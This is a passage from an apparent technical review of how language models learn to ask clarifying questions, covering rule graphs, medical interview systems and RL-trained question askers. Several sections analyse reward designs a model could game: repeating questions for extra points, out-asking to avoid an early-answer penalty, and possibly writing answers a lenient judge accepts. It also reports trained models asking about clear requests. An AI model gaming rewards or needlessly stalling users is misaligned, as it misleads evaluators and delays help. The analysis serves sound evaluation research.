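| Condition | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
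| Receives a state pension | Eligible | Ask about income |
| Income below £15,000 | Ask about children | Not eligible |
| Child under five | Eligible | Not eligible |

If the user receives a pension, the system can answer without asking the other two questions. If the user has no pension but has an income of £20,000, it can skip the question about children. If each condition is true for half of users, independently of the others, the system asks 1.75 questions on average, compared with three for a form that asks everything.

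The best order depends on who the users are. The system could instead start with income, ask about children only if the income is low, and ask about the pension only if the earlier answers don't settle the result. This takes 2.25 questions on average. If only 10% of users receive a pension, this is slightly better than starting with the pension, which then takes 2.35. The rules don't include how many users receive a pension, so a system would have to estimate this or learn it from past users.

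The second order also shows why a DAG can be more compact than a tree. Users with a high income and users with a low income but no young child must both be asked about the pension. A tree would contain this question twice, while a DAG can join the two paths at one node.

Li and colleagues' graphs have a theoretical guarantee of *logical completeness*, which helps them capture all the conditional logic in the documents. Graphs can do this for yes-or-no conditions because $k$ conditions have $2^k$ combinations of replies, and a graph can give each combination its own path to the answer that the rules require. The three conditions for the grant have eight combinations, but the graph in the table needs only four paths because some replies make the remaining conditions irrelevant. However, this kind of guarantee only covers what a graph can express, so it can't ensure that a language model has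 understood the document.

Training the model requires examples of incomplete requests paired with the rules that apply to them. These examples are scarce, so Li and colleagues generate synthetic ones, guided by paths through the conditions. A path such as "no pension, low income, young child, eligible" specifies the facts that the request should leave out and the answer they lead to, which is most of what an example needs.

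They then train the model further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines effectiveness and efficiency. Efficiency needs a small weight in this reward, especially when a mistake could deprive someone of a benefit. Suppose the heating-grant graph left out the condition about children and treated everyone with a low income as eligible. The average number of questions would fall from 1.75 to 1.5, but 12.5% of users would get a wrong answer. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward and each question subtracts $c$, the incomplete graph gains $0.25c$ from asking fewer questions and loses 0.125 from wrong answers. It would therefore earn the higher reward whenever $c$ is above 0.5.

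On three benchmarks, GPS had a higher success rate than the baseline methods and clarified requests more efficiently.

T-Reasoner, an earlier system described in *Scenario-based question answering with interacting contextual properties* (2023), also looks for missing conditions. It predicts which conditions the user's situation satisfies or contradicts, infers how the conditions relate, and decides whether it has enough information. If it doesn't, it identifies the conditions that remain unsatisfied. A chatbot could put these into its answer instead of asking about them: "You can get the grant if you receive a state pension, or if your income is below £15,000 and you have a child under five."

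When the rule is simple, this conditional answer, like a short list of interpretations, is better than asking the user a series of questions. It also lets the user keep their income private. Questions become more useful when the rules run to several pages or when most conditions don't apply to the user.

### When the graph is wrong

CPR and GPS both reduce the number of questions by ruling out options, so an error in the graph can eliminate the right answer before the system has asked about it. In CPR, an artist whose "dance" link is missing is ruled out as soon as Tom asks for dance music. If 10% of such links were missing at random, an artist who had all three attributes a user confirmed would remain a candidate only 73% of the time. CPR's tests can't detect this problem because the simulated user confirms an attribute only if the dataset links it to the target item.

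In GPS, the language model builds the graph, so the graph can be wrong if the model misreads a rule or the search misses one. If the model reads "an income below £15,000 *and* a child under five" as "*or*", a childless user with a low income appears to be eligible, and the system never asks about children. If the search misses the page with the rule about pensions, a pensioner with an income of £20,000 is judged "not eligible" after one question. In both cases the conversation is short and looks competent. Training could reinforce the mistake if the model that writes the synthetic examples makes it too.

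Testing the choice of questions separately from the reading of rules helps show where such a system fails. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a benchmark with 5,251 problems, includes logic puzzles that state the rules explicitly. In one, smart people are jittery, and people who are both jittery and worried are pleasant. Given that someone is smart, a model can infer that they are jittery, so asking about that would waste a question. Asking whether they are worried could prove that they are pleasant. Each problem has versions with the same starting facts but different answers, so a model can't do well by always giving the most likely answer.

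Another approach is to learn from experts without building a graph. *Grounded in Reality* describes an expert's conversation as a walk through an *implicit* graph, in which nodes are pieces of information and links lead to natural follow-up questions. Two experts can collect the same facts in different orders, which gives DPO conflicting signals about what to ask next. Learn-to-Ask avoids this conflict because its target is the set of facts the expert had yet to collect, regardless of their order. Learning from experts removes the risk of misreading a document, but if benefits advisers rarely asked about pensions, the model probably wouldn't either.

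For a system like GPS, the simplest safeguard is to give the deciding condition with the answer: "You aren't eligible, because your income is above £15,000 and you have no other qualifying circumstances that I know of." A pensioner who reads this has a reason to mention the pension. This kind of explanation is less helpful in CPR, where the path from "dance" to "rock" shows why an artist is on the list but not which artists are missing.

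## Medical interviews guided by a knowledge graph

A patient may not realise that it matters how suddenly a headache began, so doctors ask. Several systems try to do the same with a medical knowledge graph, which links diseases to their symptoms. Their questions are *goal-directed*, meaning that the patient's request is already clear enough and each answer should bring the diagnosis closer.

### What people left out and what they overlooked

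In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, imagined being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and naming any one counted as correct.

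Participants were randomly assigned to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any resource they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

| A relevant condition appeared in (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
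| The conversation with the participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

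Symptoms that people forgot to mention explain only part of the gap in the table. More than half of the loss came after the model had already named a relevant condition, when participants left it out of their answers. The average falls by about 26 points between the first row and the second, and by at least 34 between the second and the third.

Missing symptoms don't explain all of the first 26 points either. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those they never added any more. For example, someone with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In other conversations the model was at fault. In two replies it focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in two conversations it started with a correct suggestion but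 added wrong ones as the participant gave more details.

Better questions might still have reduced the later loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they chose from the suggestions barely better than chance. A model with more information might have offered one clear answer. The study can't show this because it didn't test a chatbot that took a proper history, and its models date from 2024.

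### When asking lowered accuracy

Simply telling a model to ask questions may not help. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into interviews. The model saw a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while a simulated patient held the rest of the record. When models could choose between asking and answering, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer at once from the initial facts alone. GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% when it had to answer at once, 42.2% when it could ask questions, and 55.8% when it had the full record.

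In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for facts that weren't in the record. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points after Li, Balachandran and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote each conversation as a paragraph, which put it slightly above its score without asking questions. So its questions had produced useful facts, but it used them badly when they came as a dialogue. The Cambridge example carries the same risk that a longer conversation will cause new errors.

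In a separate confidence check before each turn, the model described what information was still missing and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It did this three times and asked a question if the average rating was too low. The check improved accuracy by 22.3% relative to the basic version, closing about half of the gap between accuracy with only the initial facts and accuracy with the full record.

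Newer general models ask questions more readily. In *PSEBench* (2026), models sort reports of incidents that put patients at risk, and some reports lack a necessary fact. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per incomplete report. Three medical models almost never asked. The small Llama 3.1 8B usually asked four or more questions but found few of the missing facts.

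### ALFA: six qualities of a good question

Llama's problem on *PSEBench* was content. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALFA, which trains models on six qualities of a good clinical question. Three apply to any question: it should be clear, focus on one gap in information, and be something the patient can answer. The other three are medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and wording that doesn't steer towards one disease.

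The training data comes from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors about health problems. A language model rewrote each follow-up question to make it better or worse on a single quality, such as clarity, which produced about 80,000 preference pairs. The researchers used DPO to train one model for each of six qualities, then averaged the models' parameters. They tested the averaged model in the *MediQ* simulator on 302 multiple-choice questions based on forum posts, with a separate model giving the final answer.

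| Training of the model that asks | Correct answers (%): 3B model | Correct answers (%): 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning on people's questions | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Preference pairs with one "better or worse" label | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| ALFA | 87.8 | 88.1 |

Preference training clearly helped, but the evidence for separating the qualities is weaker. ALFA's lead over the single label is 12 questions for the smaller model and seven for the larger, and medical experts liked the two smaller models' questions equally. Removing the pairs about steering lowered the smaller model's score the most of any single quality, to 81.8%.

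Another result supports Zhang, Knox and Choi's argument for judging questions by what follows them. GPT-4o preferred the questions from one version of ALFA, trained with PPO on all the pairs together, to the untrained model's 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the version in the table. Yet this version got fewer answers right (84.8%) than the one in the table, which suggests that a question can look good without helping with the diagnosis.

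### One turn of MedKGI

*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by how the answer would change a list of possible diagnoses, and needs no training. At each turn, a language model lists the diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, and the system looks them up in PrimeKG, a large medical knowledge graph. It can then ask only about symptoms that the graph links to at least one disease on the list. In trials, the system worked best with five candidate diseases.

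The system estimates how likely each disease is and calculates which symptoms would bring the largest information gain. The language model then writes a question about them. After the patient replies, it updates a structured record of complaints, symptoms and test results, changing only what the reply confirms. The next diagnosis is based on this record and the last three exchanges, which avoids the long transcripts that GPT-3.5 handled poorly in *MediQ*.

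Suppose a patient has a severe headache. The system currently gives migraine a probability of 50%, meningitis 30% and a bleed around the brain 20%. It can ask about a stiff neck, which the graph links to meningitis and the bleed, or about sensitivity to light, which the graph links to all three.

To calculate the gain, the system needs to know how often each disease causes each symptom. PrimeKG's links don't include this, so MedKGI assumes that

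$$P(s \mid D) = \frac{1}{|N(D)|},$$

where $N(D)$ is the set of symptoms that the graph links to disease $D$. If each disease here has four linked symptoms, each symptom has a probability of 1/4. The example takes the probability as zero where there is no link.

| Reply | Migraine | Meningitis | Bleed | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
| Stiff neck: yes | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
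| Stiff neck: no | 57% | 26% | 17% | 1.40 |
| Sensitive to light: yes or no | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |

The chance of a stiff neck is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.125$. The expected entropy after asking about it is $0.125 \times 0.97 + 0.875 \times 1.40 \approx 1.35$, so the question gains about 0.14 bits. Asking about sensitivity to light would gain nothing because that symptom is equally likely with all three diseases, so the system asks about the stiff neck.

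The ranking is sensible, but the numbers are unrealistic. If 80% of people with meningitis or a bleed had a stiff neck, asking about it would yield 0.61 bits of information, and a "no" would cut the combined probability of these two diseases from 50% to 17%, rather than to 43%. The assumption also penalises diseases that researchers have described thoroughly. If one disease has four linked symptoms and another has 40, a symptom they share counts ten times as strongly as evidence for the first, however common it is in the second.

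The starting probabilities are also questionable. They come from the similarity between the embeddings of each disease's name and the patient's confirmed symptoms, which doesn't reflect how common the disease is. The system then updates these probabilities using the same symptoms, so it counts them twice.

The interview stops after 20 questions, or earlier if the list of diagnoses stays the same for a set number of turns. Before stopping early, the model looks for a symptom that could refute its current diagnoses, and it concludes only if it finds none. This is a useful check against concluding too soon, but the list can also stay the same because the questions are uninformative.

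### Fewer turns, slightly better diagnoses

Wang and colleagues tested MedKGI with small open models on simulated patients. The cases came from American medical exams (MedQA), a Chinese medical benchmark (CMB) and the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). AgentClinic, the simplest baseline, lets the model ask any question. DDO divides the interview between several agents. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, with the average number of turns in brackets.

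| System | MedQA: Qwen3 | MedQA: Llama 3.1 | CMB: Qwen3 | CMB: Llama 3.1 | NEJM: Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | 59.4 (11.3) | 50.0 (10.4) | 58.3 (10.0) | 59.6 (11.2) | 54.6 (13.3) |
| MediQ | 61.3 (13.8) | 49.1 (13.9) | 65.6 (13.8) | 60.9 (15.0) | 65.5 (14.5) |
| DDO | 61.3 (17.3) | 50.9 (18.4) | 63.6 (17.4) | 60.9 (18.0) | 70.7 (17.9) |
| MedKGI | 69.8 (9.1) | 53.8 (10.2) | 68.2 (9.1) | 60.3 (9.7) | 69.1 (10.5) |

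MedKGI took the fewest turns in every column, and no system in the full comparison beat it by more than two points on accuracy. Its accuracy gains are less certain than they look, because the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of only 106 cases for MedQA, 151 for CMB and 55 for NEJM. At those sizes, its largest lead over MediQ is nine cases.

The system's accuracy on MedQA with Qwen3 fell from 69.8% to 44.3% without the graph, to 57.6% without the patient record, and to 31.1% when it picked symptoms at random. But AgentClinic, which questions patients with neither a graph nor a record, scored 59.4%. All three reduced versions did worse than that, so the drops exaggerate what each part adds. The 10-point gain over AgentClinic is a fairer estimate of what the whole system adds.

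Information gain also works without a graph, and the benefit looks similar. In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), the language model estimates the probabilities and writes the candidate questions itself. The calculation treats closely related diseases as partly the same, so it doesn't waste questions on telling two kinds of pneumonia apart. In 469 test cases with nearly all the clinical details hidden, asking questions raised accuracy by 26.9 points over an immediate diagnosis, but letting the same model ask its own choice of questions achieved most of that improvement. Choosing questions by information gain added 5.7 points and saved about one question per case.

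### Recovering the questions that clinicians would ask

MedKGI asks one question at a time. KG-Followup, the system presented in *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), instead generates a set of follow-up questions from a patient's first message, as a clinic might before an appointment. A language model first generates questions without the graph, and the system then uses PrimeKG to find more in two ways.

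The model first extracts the symptoms and diseases from the message and any health record. The system then explores the graph around each one, looks for concepts that these neighbourhoods share, and has the model write questions about the ten most relevant concepts.

Second, the model names four possible diagnoses that could explain the symptoms, two among the most serious and two among the mildest. For each pair of symptom and diagnosis, the system samples 30 of the shortest paths between them in the graph. The model picks the path that best fits the patient and asks about the concepts along it. In one case, a man with sharp stomach pains says he is "really gassy". A path leads from flatulence through "abdominal symptom" and "diarrheal disease" towards diseases of the liver and bile ducts, so the model asks about diarrhoea.

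Sun and colleagues present this question as one the unaided model missed. But that model had already asked about "changes in bowel movements", and a patient with diarrhoea would probably have mentioned it in reply.

They measured recall, the share of reference questions that the generated questions cover, on two benchmarks. FollowupBench has about nine expert-written questions per case. ClinicalInquiryBench has about five, which a language model derived from doctors' marking criteria, and the important ones count for more. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet.

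| Method | ClinicalInquiryBench: questions | Recall (%) | FollowupBench: questions | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free to choose how many | 10 | 59 | 10 | 53 |
| Model alone, fixed number | 20 | 64 | 40 | 72 |
| KG-Followup | 20 | 72 | 40 | 81 |
| KG-Followup with chosen examples | 20 | 77 | 40 | 82 |

For lists of equal length, the graph raises recall by 8 or 9 points, but high recall requires a very long list. With 20 questions, the best version covers about four of the five reference questions, so about 16 of its questions match none of them. Compared with the ten questions the model generates without the graph, the patient is asked twice as many and the clinician learns roughly one more thing they wanted to know. On FollowupBench, 30 extra questions cover between two and three more reference questions.

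Sun and colleagues don't score precision because a question can be clinically sound without appearing in the reference set. This is reasonable, but it means the score doesn't penalize longer lists. To shorten one list, they merged similar questions, which cut it from 51 to 40 and lowered recall only from 79% to 77%. Having a model select 40 questions instead lowered recall to 71%. The merged list would suit a clinician who picks the five best questions, but few patients would answer all 40.

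### Gaps in the graph

Wang and colleagues count 17,080 diseases in PrimeKG but only 11,072 links between diseases and symptoms, so at least 6,000 of the diseases have no linked symptom. If one of these is on MedKGI's list, the system cannot ask about any symptom that would support it, and the formula for $P(s \mid D)$ divides by zero.

Matching names to the graph can also go wrong. If MedKGI finds no exact match for a disease, it accepts a name up to three single-letter edits away. "Hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism" are two edits apart, although one means an overactive thyroid and the other an underactive one. In *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built for traditional Chinese medicine. They warn that an early matching error can distort the rest of the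 interview, and their system asks the user to confirm each symptom it has matched.

Some useful questions aren't about symptoms, so they can't be found by following the graph's paths from symptoms to diseases. For example, when a parent asks how often a newborn should get vaccinations, one of the reference questions in ClinicalInquiryBench is which country they live in. To handle such cases, KG-Followup looks for messages that it can't map to the graph and shows the model four of them, with their reference questions, as examples (the "chosen examples" in the table).

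### Patients who say less

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MedKGI's simulated patient is more cooperative than real patients, who misremember and may not admit to embarrassing symptoms. Test results are also unrealistically easy to get, because the simulator returns them immediately and reports "normal readings" for any test the case doesn't mention, even if nobody ever did that test.

Bean and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

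Current models still depend on what patients volunteer. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), three GPT-6 models scored 9.5 to 11.6 points lower on health tasks with a private, hurried simulated user than with a more forthcoming one. In one case the hurried user asked for a focused answer, and GPT-6 Sol gave one without first getting the missing history. *PersonaChatBench* suggests briefly explaining why a question matters and then asking only a few questions.

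### When another question is too late

Information gain doesn't account for urgency. In the headache example, the patient has a 50% chance of meningitis or a bleed around the brain before the system asks anything. They need emergency care whether or not their neck is stiff, because even without stiffness the chance is still 43%, or 17% with the more realistic figures. So under the value rule, the question about neck stiffness isn't worth asking, even though it has the highest information gain.

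Two people in Bean and colleagues' study described almost this case to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking how the headache began would have revealed the difference, although the symptoms both people described were already enough reason to get help.

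Wong and colleagues illustrate MedClarify with a 50-year-old man who has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. After asking him ten questions, including one about a crackling sensation under the skin of his neck, it correctly diagnoses acute pancreatitis. Ordinary questioning wrongly suggests a heart problem after the same number of questions. In a hospital, staff would be running tests while he answered. If he were at home, the wrong diagnosis after his first message might be safer than the correct one after ten questions, because it would send him to hospital.

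A system therefore needs a way to stop asking and hand the patient to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three recent models choose between diagnosing, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness, and at least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 asked for more half the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Qwen was more willing to diagnose after receiving another fact, but there was weaker evidence that its diagnoses became more accurate.

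Handovers also vary in urgency, which is why the participants in Bean and colleagues' study chose among five courses of action. KG-Followup names the worst plausible diagnoses, which is a good start, but it uses them only to write more questions. A chatbot for the public should check for those diagnoses before it calculates any information gain. It should tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and ask its questions while he waits.

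## Rewards for useful questions in software and reasoning tasks: CLARITI, AskBench and SpeakRL

In some tasks, researchers can check automatically whether a clarifying question improved the result, for example by running a program's tests, comparing an exam answer with the known one, or checking a booking against the user's request. CLARITI, AskBench and SpeakRL apply reinforcement learning to tasks like these. CLARITI and SpeakRL reward only the questions, while AskBench rewards both the questions and the final answer. Scoring a question directly takes less work than finishing the task to see whether the question helped, but it gives the model more ways to earn a reward without helping the user.

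### What a programmer needs to know

Programmers report bugs and request features in short documents called issues. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent must change a program so that it passes a set of tests. They used experts' notes on 112 vague issues to identify six kinds of missing information: what goes wrong, what should happen instead, how to implement the change, how to reproduce the problem, which software versions are involved, and what any external references contain.

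GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues three times, leaving out a random selection of these each time. An agent based on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

To estimate which omissions mattered most, the researchers used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an issue can include an error message, a version number, both or neither, and the agent's success rates are as follows.

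| The issue includes | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Only the version number | 25% |
| Only the error message | 40% |
| Both | 50% |

The error message's contribution depends on what the agent already has. It adds 20 points if it comes first (from 20% to 40%) and 25 points if it comes after the version number (from 25% to 50%). Its Shapley value is the average, 22.5 points. The version number adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between having neither item and having both.

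With $n$ items, the Shapley value of item $i$ is its average contribution over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} \big[ v(B_{i,o} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_{i,o}) \big],$$

where $B_{i,o}$ is the set of items that come before $i$ in order $o$, and $v$ is the success rate with a given set of items.

Six kinds of information can be combined in 64 ways, too many to measure each combination reliably with 700 attempts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained three simple statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information present, and calculated Shapley values for the predictions. Information about the error had the highest average value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036) had lower values.

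The researchers acknowledge that this ranking is only a rough guide, because the confidence intervals overlap. They also averaged absolute values, so a kind of information that made success less likely would rank as high as one that made it more likely by the same amount. The statistical models may not predict success very well either. The paper reports that they were more than 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if only 23.7% of the attempts succeeded, always guessing "failure" would be right 76.3% of the time.

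The paper concludes that people most often leave out information that matters less, but its figures for this are inconsistent. According to the text, 65% of the vague issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked information about the error, but a table gives these figures the other way round. If the table is right, people most often omit the most valuable information.

### Questions the user can answer

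A question only helps if the user can answer it, however valuable the missing information is. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as *answerable* if the complete issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. Among questions from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, the answerable ones more often asked for something the user could copy or observe, such as an error log ("Share the stack trace"). They also tended to ask for exact values, small examples or simple actions. "What is the middleware execution order?" is a typical unanswerable question, because few people who report a bug would know.

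The complete issue doesn't record everything a user knows or could find out. In one case, a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, and GPT-5 nano asked whether they also appeared in other formats. The judge marked the question as unanswerable because the original issue didn't mention other formats, though the user could probably have checked in a few minutes.

### Four rewards in a row

CLARITI is a separate module that asks its questions before the programming agent starts work. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 more issues. They didn't use the agent's test results as the reward, because each attempt can take 30 steps and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. Instead, a language model scores each set of questions in four stages:

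1. **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity** is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other issues.
3. **Answerability** is the share that the complete issue answers.
4. **Relevance** is the average weight of the questions, with information about the error weighted most.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but if a set of questions scores below 0.5 on either of the first two, every later score is set to zero. Suppose the model asks four different questions, one of them redundant and two answerable, with an average weight of 0.6. The reward is $(0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 \approx 0.71$. If three of the four had been redundant, the first score would be 0.25, the other three would be zero, and the reward would be about 0.06.

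The order matters because a redundant question would otherwise look answerable. For example, if an issue already says that a build failed with exit code 1, the complete issue also answers "What exit code does the build return?" The diversity stage deals with another shortcut, asking for the software version and a short example whatever the problem is.

### Fewer questions, about as many fixes

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 issues from software projects that were not in its training data. A simulated user answered questions using the complete issue. The table includes versions of CLARITI with parts of the training removed.

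| Source of questions | Issues solved (%) | Answerable share | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, fine-tuning only | 24.2 | 0.382 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, no answerability stage | 24.4 | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, no relevance stage | 32.0 | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| Complete issue, no questions | 41.6 | – | – |

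CLARITI solved about as many issues as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. The difference in issues solved is three out of 250, which could easily be chance, but matching a much larger model with fewer questions is a good result. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that CLARITI recovers 88% of the performance achieved with complete issues, but that figure includes issues the agent could solve without asking anything. CLARITI recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost when information was missing, or 75%.

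Better priorities probably explain part of this. CLARITI asked about the error in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. For the PDF with unwanted spaces, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5's requests included a small project and the intermediate file the project generated, to see whether the spaces came from the typesetting system.

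It is less clear that answerability made the difference. Removing the answerability stage cut the share of issues solved from 36.8% to 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 0.373 to 0.341, and GPT-5 nano solved more issues (29.6%) with a slightly lower share (0.339). Fine-tuning alone gave a higher share than the full method but solved far fewer issues, so something the scores don't capture must also have changed. Even for CLARITI, the judge considered most questions redundant or unanswerable.

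### AskBench: missing facts and false claims

CLARITI's training data contains incomplete requests, but a request can also be complete but wrong. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, cover both cases with AskBench, which turns exam questions into conversations. Its two parts, AskMind and AskOverconfidence, each have 400 items, 100 from each of four existing tests of mathematics, medicine, graduate-level science and general reasoning.

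For AskMind, a language model removes or blurs important details in a question and lists them in a *rubric*, a checklist for a judge. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his heart tracing (ECG). The rewritten question is "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The rubric lists his age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the ECG.

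For AskOverconfidence, the language model keeps all the facts and adds false claims, which the rubric lists. One question asks how the diabetes drug metformin works. In the new version, the user confidently says it works by making the pancreas release insulin, then asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The model being tested has to point out that metformin mainly reduces the liver's production of glucose.

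The judge, Qwen3-30B, also plays the user and reveals a missing detail only if the model asks for it. The model has three turns and must answer by the last one. An audit of 50 items from each part found few serious faults, but about a tenth of the AskMind rubrics were incomplete, and some removed details weren't essential to the answer.

### Penalising an early answer

Zhao and colleagues used similar conversations, based on other mathematical and medical questions, to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. At each turn, the judge checks whether the model has asked a question or given an answer, and which rubric items its latest message covers.

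| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Asks about some rubric items | +0.8 |
| Asks about every rubric item at once | +1.0 |
| Final turn: answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Final turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Final turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

The model loses 2 points for answering early, even if the answer is correct, so a lucky guess about the patient with chest pain earns less than an irrelevant question. The model can't gain by guessing what the user meant, a habit that Zhang, Knox and Choi blame on single-turn preferences.

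The penalty formula has no exception for a model that has already asked about everything. If "final turn" means the last one allowed, a model that gets all the information it needs on the first turn would still lose 2 points by answering on the second, so it would score higher by asking another question. The rewards also depend only on the items in the latest message, even if earlier messages covered them, so repeating a question that covers the whole rubric could earn another point.

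Zhao and colleagues trained one model for each part of AskBench. In the table, "covered" is the percentage of conversations in which the model dealt with every rubric item before answering, and "redundant" is the percentage in which it kept asking afterwards.

| Model | AskMind: correct | Covered | Redundant | AskOverconfidence: correct | Covered | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 44.3 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
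| Trained on missing facts | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 21.0 |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7 | 80.7 | 14.1 | 54.8 | 89.4 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 2.5 |

Both trained models nearly doubled the original model's accuracy on AskMind. They also improved in areas outside their training. Training on missing facts raised accuracy from 9.0% to 46.3% on the graduate-level science questions in AskMind, and from 32.0% to 53.9% on QuestBench-Math, a separate set of incomplete mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on example conversations worked less well. It reached 42.5% on AskMind and cut the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, from 52.6 to 24.7 out of 100, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 60.6.

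A strong model can often answer correctly without asking about every missing detail on the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the whole rubric in only 12.4% of AskMind conversations but still got 56.7% right.

A model rarely needs to ask a question when a user makes a false claim, because the user has supplied all the facts and the model can correct the mistake and answer in the same message. In the published metformin conversation, the assistant corrects the user and then asks whether they really meant metformin, which they had already named three times. Training on false claims led to redundant questions like this in 46.3% of conversations, and to fewer correct answers than training on missing facts. A stricter version of the test forbids answering on the first turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1%, so its score reflects compliance with the format more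 than skill at correcting mistakes.

The training also made the model ask about clear requests. Yang and colleagues used a set of task instructions called IN3 to test CLAIM. On this set, the share of clear tasks the model answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5% after training on missing facts and to 50% after training on false claims. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is unsurprising, though, because the reward never favours an immediate answer.

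### When the judge can be fooled

Some of the scores on the original, complete exam questions are hard to explain. Training the small model to correct false claims raised its accuracy on the medical questions from 65.3% to 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Learning to correct users shouldn't teach a model that much medicine. The same model got only 56.6% right when the medical questions included a false claim but still contained every fact, even though it had first dealt with all the false claims in 96.9% of cases.

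Overlap between the training and test questions is one possible explanation. Another is that the model learned to write answers that the judge accepts too easily, because the same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the tests. When Zhao and colleagues compared three judges on 50 AskMind conversations, the judges agreed on at least 96% of the final answers. A fourth judge also ranked the trained model above the original on AskMind. These checks make the AskMind results more credible, but they didn't cover the scores on complete questions.

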